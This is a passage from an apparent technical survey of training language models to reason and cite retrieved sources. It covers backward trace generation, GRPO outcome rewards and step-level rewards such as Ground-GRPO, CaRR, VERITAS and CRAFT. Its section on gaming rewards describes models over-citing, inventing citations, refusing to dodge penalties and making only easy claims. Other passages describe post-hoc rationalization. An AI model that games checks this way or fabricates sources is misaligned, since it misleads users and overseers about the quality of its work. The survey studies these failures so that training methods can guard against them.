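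*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* extends the approach by training a model to sample traces in proportion to their posterior weights. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) extends it by alternating between inferring the unwritten thoughts behind ordinary text and training on them, so that the improved model can infer better thoughts in the next round.

### Writing the trace with the answer in view

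A model that already has the correct answer needs only one attempt to write a trace that ends in it. To build InstructRAG, Wei, Chen and Meng gave Llama 3 8B a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to the answer. They then either fine-tuned the same model on these traces or put some of them in its prompt as examples, and tested it without giving it the answer.

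A program checked whether each trace contained the text of the correct answer. When at least one document contained the answer, 98% of the traces passed. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was good, because the model only had to repeat an answer that was in its prompt.

InstructRAG improved on the best competing method by an average of 8.3% in relative terms across five question sets. That figure mostly reflects answer accuracy. Wei, Chen and Meng measured citations on only one of the sets, ASQA, and the table shows those results for Llama 3 8B.

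| Method | Answer correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the passages only | 40.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Prompted with example answers | 42.6 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| Prompted with example traces | 44.7 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 43.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 47.6 | 65.7 | 70.5 |

Wei, Chen and Meng found that putting example reasoning traces in the prompt improved citations considerably compared with putting example answers there. Fine-tuning on the traces gave more correct answers but worse citations than showing them in the prompt. They did not train for citation quality and reported no citation scores for the model fine-tuned on answers, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning on reasoning improves citations.

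The accuracy gains may be overstated too. The main measure counts an answer as right if the expected text appears anywhere in the output, which favours models that write long explanations. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the fine-tuned model led the model trained on answers by 9.1 points under this measure, but by only 4.6 when GPT-4o judged the answers.

Wei, Chen and Meng also changed what the trace writer could see. These scores measure answer correctness after fine-tuning.

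| What the trace writer had | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and documents | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Documents only | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Answer only | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| No writer, traces filled in from a template | 59.6 | 46.3 |

Hiding the answer lowered scores by only about a point, so a designer can leave it out with little loss. Traces written without the documents explained the answer from memory, yet they kept two-thirds of the gain over training on answers alone on PopQA, and over a third on ASQA. This is more worrying for citation, because much of the benefit evidently didn't depend on tracing the answer through the documents.

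*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same backward method to citations in research papers instead of question answering. Given a draft paragraph, the system decides where a citation is needed, searches for papers, and chooses one. Its training data came from the LaTeX source files of 10,893 computer science papers. LaTeX is a typesetting language that marks each citation with a command identifying the reference, so the files record what each paper cited and where.

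Huang, Li and colleagues turned the papers' introductions into three training sets:

- For choosing positions, they removed the citations from paragraphs and had the model restore the markers. DeepSeek-V3 labelled each citation as mandatory or optional. This gave 31,118 examples, including a test set.
- For planning searches, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the paragraph and the title and abstract of the paper the authors had cited. It wrote a reason for the citation and keywords that would find the paper. This gave 7,079 paragraphs.
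- For running the whole process, they took the search results and actions from successful runs and had DeepSeek-V3 write the thoughts that connected them. Of the 2,000 examples, 1,500 began with vague keywords, so that the trace had to explain why the search had failed and try again.

The reasons and thoughts therefore all came after the choices they explain. To check the search data, Huang, Li and colleagues took 100 examples and replaced the keywords in half of them with unrelated ones. Five language models judged whether the keywords fitted the cited paper and were right 90.6% of the time. This check did not test the reasoning that accompanies the keywords.

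In the full test, a trained system of 4-billion-parameter models scored 37.5 F1 at finding both the right position and the exact paper, compared with 33.1 for the best of the much larger models. Replacing the model trained on connecting thoughts with an untrained one lowered the score by only 1.1 points, or by 4.3 points when an automatic judge could also accept other suitable papers. Replacing the search planner lowered the exact-match score by 21.7 points, but the planner was trained on keywords as well as reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The test also treats the originally cited paper as the correct answer, though it may not support the sentence that cites it.

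### Does seeing the answer teach post-rationalization?

The objection to all these backward traces is that they teach a model to settle on an answer and then justify it. The posterior p(z | x, y) also depends on the answer, but it favours traces that the model would be likely to write unaided, so using the answer is not a flaw in itself. A model with a hint, however, can write traces that it would almost never produce without one, and a student trained on them has to imitate steps that only make sense if you already know the answer.

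Phan and colleagues trained a separate model to write traces from the question and answer. It wrote almost exactly what the ordinary model would have written, then added the correct answer at the end. For a problem about the profit on a house, its trace calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer of $70,000. They abandoned that method. For GSM8K, they also stopped including the answer in the prompt used to write TRICE's first traces, because training was slower and the results were worse.

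The most direct study is Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They took 10,000 user queries with reference answers and had a model write traces from both. One of their measures is how much easier each next word of the trace becomes to predict when the answer is visible. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the next word, q the question, a the answer, and r_t the trace so far:

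A_traj = average over t of [H(next word | q, r_t) − H(next word | q, a, r_t)]

A high A_traj means the answer influences the writing throughout, even if the trace never mentions it. When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its traces shared fewer words with the answer, but A_traj rose and models trained on those traces did worse. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

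Having the model write an outline first worked better. The outline lists steps without specific values, such as "calculate the ratio", and the model then writes the full trace from it. Training on traces from a refined version of this method improved results by up to 10 points over training on traces from a model told to hide the answer. The model still sees the answer when it writes the outline, so the method reduces the answer's influence on the trace without removing it. The experiments did not involve citations.

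Showing a model the correct answer while it writes reasoning traces can improve accuracy. Rationalization, which does this, raised STaR's score on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, and InstructRAG did slightly better with the answer in view than without it. But both results measure only whether answers are correct, and a model can answer more questions correctly while reasoning backwards from an answer. Hiding the answer may not prevent this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from earlier findings that on some tasks a model's answer may already be fixed before it writes any reasoning.

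Filtering removes only some of the bad backward traces. Checking the final answer cannot identify them, because a model that has seen the answer will nearly always reproduce it. Checking entailment is better, since it removes traces that cite the wrong passage. But it compares only texts, so a trace built by starting from the known answer and finding passages to match can still pass.

To remove those traces, a filter has to test whether the passages affected the response. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed a suitable signal for choosing citations and training models to cite. Deleting the cited text should make the same response less likely if the citation is necessary, and keeping only the cited text should preserve the response if the citation is sufficient. Using this signal for training and selection raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long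 documents.

Deleting passage [2] after trace B is written might not change the answer, even though the model had relied on the passage, because the trace already states that Venn was born in 1881. To apply this test, the student would have to write a new trace without seeing passage [2] or the reference answer. If it still answered "50 or 51", the original trace would be a poor example of reasoning from the passages.

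## Rewarding correct answers and supported citations

Reinforcement learning doesn't need traces to imitate, because a program can score the model's final answer and citations alone. This score is called an outcome reward.

### How an outcome reward trains the trace

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It computes each output's advantage, A_i, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the advantage is positive, training makes every word of the output more likely, including the words of the trace, which nobody has judged. If traces that check which Harlow Bridge a passage describes tend to end in rewarded answers, the model will write more of them.

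GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρ_i be the probability of output i under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Training maximizes the group's average of

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from an output with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%.

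Suppose a model writes four answers to the Harlow Bridge question, and each answer scores 1 or 0 for correctness and 1 or 0 for citation. The table shows their advantages under three rewards.

| Answer | Correct, supported | Answer reward only | Sum of both | Citation counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Venn was 50 or 51 [3]" | 1, 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.30 |
| "Venn was 50 or 51 [1][2]" | 1, 1 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
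| "The bridge opened in 1932 [1]" | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| "Venn was 41 or 42 [1]" | 0, 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

With an answer-only reward, the model learns to cite passage [3] as readily as [1] and [2]. Adding the citation score separates the two correct answers. The four rewards are then 1, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. (Conventions for the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance would turn 1.41 into 1.22.)

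Adding the two rewards gives a correct answer with a bad citation the same score as a well-cited sentence that doesn't answer the question. *GDPO* (2026) describes a related problem. If one of two outputs earns no reward, the other has the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO therefore normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the advantage of the output that earned both. With this method, the advantages in the table would be 0, 2, 0 and −2, so the tie would remain. Giving credit for citations only when the answer is correct breaks the tie, as the last column shows.

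If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, suspected that this holds small models back. They trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions. Exact-match accuracy rose from 9.2% to 27.1% when only exact answers earned a reward, and to about 31% when partly correct answers earned some credit. They did not record how often whole groups scored zero, so the explanation is untested. If it is right, a citation score might help too, by giving different rewards to outputs whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

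### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* trained Llama 2 7B to write cited answers without a reasoning trace. The model first learned to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. In further training, it received a reward of 0.2 for each expected piece of information in its answer and a penalty of 0.2 for each one missing. Two more rewards likewise added or subtracted 0.2, one based on the ALCE recall of each sentence and the other on the ALCE precision of each citation.

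The researchers placed each reward at the relevant point in the text, such as the end of a sentence or the closing bracket of a citation. Suppose the model writes "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Venn was 51 when it opened [1][2]." The recall reward is +0.2 at the end of the first sentence and −0.2 at the end of the second. These would cancel out if they were added into a single reward for the whole answer.

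The best results came from two rounds of training. In the first, the model wrote answers one sentence at a time, a program kept the partial answers with the highest rewards, and the model then trained on the best finished answer. The second round used reinforcement learning. The table compares separate rewards with a single overall reward.

| Llama 2 7B | Recall, ambiguous questions | Precision, ambiguous questions | Recall, "how" and "why" | Precision, "how" and "why" |
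|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| With one overall reward | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| With separate rewards | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Separate rewards did better on both sets, although citations hardly improved on questions with a list of answers. The rewards were also the test measures, so some of the gain may come from learning what the entailment model accepts. In 30 answers the researchers read from the best model, 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, even though training had made the model copy more.

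Rewarding correctness alone made the citations worse. In a version trained only on ambiguous questions and only for the first round, removing both citation rewards lowered citation recall from 77.7 to 49.5 and raised correctness by one point.

### Ground-GRPO: answering, citing and refusing

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to models that reason before they cite. Its method, Ground-GRPO, trains the model in two stages, first on 300 questions answerable from the supplied passages, then on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the passages. The model writes eight outputs for each question.

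| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| A statement with an expected answer and supporting citations | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| A statement with an expected answer and wrong citations | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| A statement without an expected answer | 0 |
| Second stage, answerable question: the model tries to answer | 0.5 extra |
| Second stage, answerable question: the model refuses | 0 |
| Second stage, unanswerable question: the model refuses | 0.85 to 1 |
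| Second stage, unanswerable question: the model answers | 0 |

The model also earns up to 2 points for placing its trace and answer between the right markers. If it gets the format wrong, it receives only partial credit for the markers and nothing for the answer. The reward for a refusal depends on how closely its wording matches a standard refusal.

These numbers determine when answering earns more than refusing. Suppose the passages contain the answer with probability p, and the model would then state it in one well-cited sentence. Answering earns 1.5p on average and refusing earns about 1 − p, so answering is better if p is above 0.4. If the model would cite the wrong passage, answering earns only 0.5p, so p has to be above 0.67 for answering to be better.

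The penalty for wrong citations also discourages models from answering when they should refuse. When Sim and colleagues removed it, two Qwen3 models answered nearly every question. Qwen3 8B's correct-refusal score on questions with a list of answers fell from 68.0 to 22.8.

Sim and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on the three ALCE question sets. Qwen3 4B and 8B can run in either mode. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, they compared the ordinary version with one that DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. Before Ground-GRPO training, the models with reasoning had higher Trust-Scores in eight of nine comparisons, mostly because they were better at refusing. Training then raised the score by an average of 11.5 points with reasoning and 7.0 without.

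Training without reasoning can fail, as it did with the ordinary LLaMA model. Before training, the model answered only 1–4% of the questions. Afterwards it answered all of them, although the passages contained answers to only 64% of the ambiguous questions, 30% of the list questions and 21% of the "how" and "why" questions. It scored 0.9 out of 100 for answer correctness on the list questions.

The first stage gives no reward for refusing, so it may have taught the model never to refuse. If all eight outputs in the second stage answer an unanswerable question, none earns a reward for doing so, and GRPO has no refusal to reinforce. Even so, training the reasoning models in two stages gave a better Trust-Score than the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons.

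The results on ExpertQA, whose questions were not used in training, are less favourable to reasoning. The table shows each score before and after Ground-GRPO.

| Model | Reasoning | Trust-Score | Citation quality | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | No | 38.1 → 35.2 | 52.8 → 46.3 | 98% → 98% |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 40.7 → 46.4 | 40.8 → 52.3 | 82% → 69% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 39.1 → 60.9 | 54.2 → 82.5 | 99% → 29% |
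| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 42.2 → 52.6 | 42.7 → 57.1 | 83% → 53% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | No | 39.6 → 30.2 | 48.2 → 47.5 | 90% → 100% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Yes | 27.7 → 47.1 | 23.5 → 39.4 | 98% → 45% |

Before training, all three models cited worse on ExpertQA with reasoning than without it, although reasoning had raised Qwen3's citation quality on the ALCE questions by 5 to 25 points. After training, Qwen3 8B without reasoning was the best system on ExpertQA. Reasoning made training more reliable, since all three reasoning models improved, but it was not necessary for good citations.

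### CaRR: rewarding a complete chain of evidence

A reward can also depend on whether the citations cover every link between the question and the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) for agents that search the web over many steps. The training questions describe people, places and other things without naming them, so the agent has to identify these hidden entities to reach the answer.

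Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements with placeholders for the hidden entities. These statements form the rubric, or checklist. For example, suppose the question is when a bridge opened, given that it shares its name with a bridge in another town and that its designer was born in 1881. Let E0 be the year, E1 the bridge and E2 the designer. The rubric would be:

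1. E1 shares its name with a bridge in another town.
2. E2 designed E1.
3. E2 was born in 1881.
4. E1 opened in E0.

A judge model then scores the agent's final response in three steps:

1. It checks which entities the response names, here the Harlow Bridge, Ada Venn and 1932. A statement can count only if the response names all its entities.
2. It checks whether the cited pages support each statement with the names filled in.
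3. It keeps only statements that connect to the answer through other supported statements.

If the pages support every statement except the second, nothing links Venn to the bridge, so her year of birth doesn't count either. The score is 2/4. Without the connectivity check, an agent could earn credit by naming any engineer born in 1881.

Zhang and colleagues add this score to GRPO only when the answer is correct:

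R = (1 − α) · R_answer + α · R_answer · (rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

With α set to 0.3, a correct answer earns 0.7 if it satisfies none of the rubric and 1 if it has the group's highest rubric score. A wrong answer earns 0.

In one training question, the clues begin with a charity that funds three health organizations and lead through a Canadian city to a scenic road. An agent rewarded only for correct answers named the right authority for the road, but in its trace it had guessed that the city was Ottawa instead of Kingston. The agent trained with CaRR identified each link and cited a page for it.

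The table shows accuracy for a model with 30 billion parameters when it had twice as much room for its searches as in training.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| With an answer-only reward | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| With the CaRR reward | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three agents' responses to BrowseComp questions that all of them had solved. On average, the cited pages supported 6.2 of about 10 rubric statements after imitation, 5.3 after answer-only training and 6.6 with CaRR. The answer-only reward made the evidence worse even on questions the agent answered correctly. With CaRR, an average of 5.2 statements were both supported and connected to the answer, so about half the rubric still earned no credit.

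The main weakness for citation is that the judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent that cited the right pages but attached each one to the wrong sentence would still receive the full reward. The method also depends on questions that a model can split into a chain of facts, and open-ended questions often can't be split this way.

### AttriCite: rewarding the choice of source

A simpler reward checks only whether the model finds a known source. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, hid one citation in each, and trained Qwen3-4B to find the cited paper. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching an index of papers or reading a paper. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the cited paper and 0 otherwise. It gives a short reason with each action, but Choi and colleagues turned off its longer reasoning mode.

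Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 72.0%. On biomedical papers, which were not in the training data, training raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1%.

Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of the passages after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Choi and colleagues also tried adding 0.1 to the reward whenever the right paper appeared in the results. With 350 training passages this lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and with 1,000 it made little difference.

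This reward is hard to game because the model has to choose exactly one real paper. But the author's choice is an imperfect standard. In an audit of 100 passages, the cited paper directly supported the text in 68 and only provided background in 20. For 15 of the passages, a different paper could plausibly have fitted, but a model that chose it would have received no reward.

### How a model can game these rewards

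A model can most easily satisfy a reward for support by citing too much, since adding passage [3] to "Venn was 50 or 51 [1][2]" doesn't lower its recall. The usual rule-based reward, as *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes it, checks for the markers of the right passages, so [1][2][3] satisfies it too. Something similar happened in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model learned to write critiques of answers. When the reward measured how many of the human critics' points the model had covered, the model wrote too many critiques.

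Rewarding a model for the number of sources it cites is riskier still, because it can invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained an evaluator on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. The evaluator rated the output of models with further training after the base stage higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. These models also invented citations much more often when asked for sources, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training and so could not show that the reward caused this.

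*DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research agents, checks that each cited source appears in the agent's search results. Its precision check tests whether the cited texts are relevant as a group, so it can miss one unnecessary citation among several good ones. CaRR limits unnecessary citations more crudely, by reading at most 20 cited pages.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a stricter reward, the harmonic mean of joint support and the share of cited sources that support the claim individually. If "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" cites all three passages, it scores 0.5 instead of 1, because only one of them supports it alone. But "Venn was 50 or 51 [1][2]" would score 0 with a strict judge, because neither passage supports it alone. The rule therefore penalizes over-citing, but it also penalizes claims that combine sources. The fine-grained precision reward avoids this problem because it checks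 whether each citation is needed alongside the others.

A model can also avoid being marked down for wrong citations by leaving difficult claims uncited. *DR Tulu* has a judge decide whether each uncited claim needs a citation. In the fine-grained method, an uncited sentence loses the recall reward.

Some of Pham and colleagues' models learned to avoid unsupported claims by refusing to answer. Ground-GRPO discourages this by giving no reward for refusing an answerable question, but the LLaMA model shows that training can also make a model refuse too rarely. Rewards for format carry a similar risk. One run by Jayadas and colleagues gave a small reward for well-formed wrong answers. Of the three versions compared, it had the highest training reward but the lowest rate of exact answers.

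A model can also earn citation rewards by making only claims that are easy to support. When the fine-grained method rewarded citations alone, the model gave 12.6% of the expected answers to list questions, down from 17.5%. When Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO to models already trained to imitate GPT-4, citation quality rose slightly, but answer correctness fell by about 6 points on average. They suspected that the strict reward had taught the models to give one or two safe answers when the passages contained more, although strict matching of the answer text may also have lowered the scores.

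Designers can counter this by rewarding coverage as well as support. The fine-grained method deducts reward for each missing answer, and CaRR divides by the total number of statements in the rubric. In *Dr.Credit*, citation quality makes up 15% of the total reward and report quality 70%. Withholding citation credit from wrong answers also helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave citation credit to every response, their 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

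The judge's instructions can also favour easy claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes the sentence "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical" in its description of a fully supported claim. A copied sentence fits this description much better than Venn's age does, so training a model on such verdicts can reward copying instead of reasoning.

None of these safeguards can detect post-rationalization, because an answer from memory with supporting citations earns the same reward as one based on careful reading. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), three search agents trained to give correct answers post-rationalized about as often as the model they started from.

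## Rewarding the reasoning steps

An outcome reward gives the same score to every trace that ends in the same answer and citations, even if the reasoning is wrong. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. To answer one question, Qwen2.5 7B had to name the creator of a television series, work out his nationality, and find the average income in that country. It correctly named Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with a person in another passage, concluded that he was English, and gave the average salary in the United States. The answer was right because Spelling was American. Training on the outcome would have made the whole trace more likely, including the claim that he was English.

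*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that such rewards may also teach models to guess an answer and then check it. A correct guess earns the same reward as a derivation, and guessing always earns more than giving up. The paper doesn't test this conjecture.

A step reward scores parts of the trace as well as the answer. *SmartSearch* (2026) describes three common ways to score a step: estimating how often it leads to a right answer, comparing it with reference steps, and having a separate model judge it. *SubSearch* (2026) computes its scores from the model's own state, without outside judges. According to Jayadas and colleagues, several recent methods reward each search for being necessary or for the information it adds.

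The designer also has to decide which words the score should affect. Suppose a model writes a good search query for Ada Venn's year of birth and then makes a subtraction error. If the credit for the query goes into the total reward, training reinforces the error too. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with crediting only the query, which leaves the update for the subtraction unchanged.

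### VERITAS: checking each link in a search

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied agents that alternate between reasoning, searching and reading until they answer. Their training method, VERITAS, comes from three checks on the agent's trace:

- **Information to reasoning:** the reasoning after a search makes valid use of the text that the search returned.
- **Reasoning to search:** each query follows from a gap in the agent's knowledge that the preceding reasoning identified.
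- **Reasoning to answer:** the last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

An agent fails the first check if it reads that Venn was born in 1881 and then writes that it has found nothing about her birth. It fails the second if it writes that it needs her year of birth and then searches for the length of the bridge. It fails the third if it concludes "50 or 51" in its reasoning and then answers "42". Xu and colleagues call all three properties faithfulness, but the checks compare pieces of text and don't show what determined the answer.

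Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two checks, and a program did the third by searching the last piece of reasoning for the words of the answer. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent whose training had rewarded only exact answers, scored 0.564 on the first check, 0.817 on the second and 0.774 on the third on HotpotQA. In one failure, the agent was asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It found a passage that named a banker's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, then wrote that there was no information about her husband.

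Accuracy did not reliably predict these scores. Another agent, DeSA-7B, answered 42.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, close to Search-R1's 43.3%, but scored only 0.160 on the first check.

To turn the checks into a reward, Xu and colleagues added two of them to the score for an exact answer:

R = R_answer + 0.05 · R_information + 0.02 · R_reasoning-to-answer

The researchers left out the check on searches because the existing agents already did well on it. Running a large judge throughout training would have been slow and expensive, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples of retrieved text and the reasoning that followed. They used 24,000 of these to train a smaller judge for the first check. The smaller judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

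The agent trained on the answer reward alone for the first pass through the data. The other rewards then rose to full strength over half a pass. The table gives percentages averaged over seven question sets.

| Training | Exact answers | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to search | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 84.6 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format rewards | 43.6 | 36.3 | 76.4 | 15.0 |
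| VERITAS, information reward | 44.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| VERITAS, reasoning-to-answer reward | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5 | 69.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 |

The information reward raised the first score by about nine points and accuracy by 1.6. The accuracy gain is small but seems stable, since three further training runs averaged 44.2, 44.6 and 44.5. Adding the second reward had no clear benefit. The format reward slightly raised accuracy but made the traces much worse. In traces that Xu and colleagues read, the agent often went straight to its next search without reasoning about what it had just found.

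The results for individual question sets cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning led to better answers. With the information reward, the first score on Natural Questions rose from 76.2 to 93.3, but accuracy rose only from 48.2 to 48.6. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, accuracy rose from 38.1 to 42.3, but the first score rose only from 34.9 to 35.4. If the agent's answers improved because it used the passages better, the large gains in both measures should have appeared on the same question set.

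The judge's instructions were also looser than the definition of the first check. The judge had to decide only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so a trace that discusses passage [1] and then draws the wrong conclusion from it could pass. Xu and colleagues used the same small judge to train the agent and to score it afterwards, so part of the nine-point gain may be specific to that judge. Because the answers in these tests had no citations, the results don't show whether the method would improve citations.

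### CRAFT: committing to passages before reasoning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a more structured trace with passages that a search had already supplied. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write four fields: a plan that divides the question into parts, a list of the passages it will use, the reasoning with citations, and the answer. The reasoning should cite only the listed passages.

Each trace can earn up to four points. A program awards three of them:

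- One point for writing the required fields in the right order.
- One point for listing exactly the passages that the question set marks as supporting evidence, or half a point for listing some of them or adding others.
- One point for an exact answer.

The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B awards the fourth point in quarters, one for each of four checks: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only listed passages, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the cited passages support the claims in the reasoning.

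For the Harlow Bridge question, a trace that lists [1][2], does the subtraction and answers "50 or 51" earns four points. A trace that lists [1][2][3], takes 1923 from [3] and calculates 42, but still answers "50 or 51", loses half a point for the list and a quarter point because the answer doesn't follow from the calculation. If the judge also notices that passage [3] describes a different bridge, the trace loses another quarter point and earns three in total. An answer-only reward would score both traces the same because they give the same answer.

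CRAFT trains with GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole traces. The second trace's lower total therefore counts against its correct sentences as well as its mistakes.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions that require several passages. Each cell gives the percentage of exact answers, followed where available by the percentage of traces that the judge found consistent overall.

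| Training and output | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, answer only | 31.4 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| No further training, full trace | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Fine-tuning by imitation, full trace | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 50.0 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, full trace, no judge | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
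| Reinforcement learning, full trace, with judge | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

For a model of this size, the answer to the question in the paper's title is no. Rewarding the trace improved accuracy on all three sets. The improvement carried over to MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that CRAFT had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 56.6% to 63.5%. The judge found only 48.7% of the traces on that set consistent, up from 19.0%.

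Most of the benefit came from checks that a program can make. Across the trace formats that include reasoning, adding the judge's point to the reward raised accuracy and consistency by about two percentage points each and lengthened training by 22.6%. The accuracy gain is more convincing because accuracy is measured without the judge. The program's check on the passage list needs labels showing which passages support the answer, and ordinary question sets often lack them.

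Requiring the full trace did hurt accuracy for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. After training, it answered at most 1.4% of the questions in any set correctly when it wrote the full trace, compared with 24% to 37% when it wrote only the answer. The format was probably too demanding for such a small model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues had two people check the judge's work on 500 MuSiQue traces. The judge agreed with them 93% of the time on average, and least often about whether the reasoning cited only the listed passages. This supports the consistency scores for the 7B model, but the researchers say those scores measure the written trace, not the computation behind the answer.

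### Think&Cite: searching over partial answers

A designer can also use step scores without training the model. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses them to choose between partial answers while a model is writing. It builds a tree with the question at its root. Every other node adds one sentence, along with its search query, retrieved passages and citations, so a path down from the root is a draft of the answer.

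The search adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. It repeats four steps:

1. **Select a node to extend.** The program favours nodes with a high average reward, V, but adds a bonus for nodes it has visited less often. With N as the number of visits, a node s gets the score V(s) + 0.2 · √(ln N(parent) / N(s)).
2. **Write the next sentence.** The model writes a query for the information it wants next and retrieves three passages. If they don't help, it writes a criticism of the query and tries another. It then writes a sentence with up to three citations.
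3. **Score the draft.** The program adds a score for the quality of the text to one for the citations.
4. **Update the path.** The program adds one visit to each earlier node on the path and includes the new reward in its average.

Suppose the root has four visits. Three went to "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]", with an average reward of 1.20, and one went to "Ada Venn was born in 1881 [2]", with an average of 1.15. Their selection scores are 1.34 and 1.39, so the program extends the second sentence next, despite its lower average.

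Li and Ng call the two scores in step 3 progress rewards because each covers the entire draft so far. The text-quality score measures how much more probable the draft is under a preference-trained model than under a reference model. The citation score is ALCE's citation F1.

Neither score would reliably detect a reasoning error. A draft that begins "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1923 [3]" gets the full citation score even though passage [3] is about a different bridge.

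The table shows GPT-4o's results on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, including versions of Think&Cite with one part removed.

| Method | Answer correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Best of four answers, chosen by citation recall | 42.1 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| Think&Cite | 50.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Without tree search | 42.1 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
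| Without criticism of queries | 46.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| Without the text-quality score | 47.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Without the citation score | 46.7 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

Think&Cite also did better than the ordinary prompt on the other two ALCE sets. On "how" and "why" questions, citation recall rose from 53.1 to 85.6 and correctness from 20.3 to 25.9. On questions with a list of answers, correctness doubled from 22.2 to 45.2.

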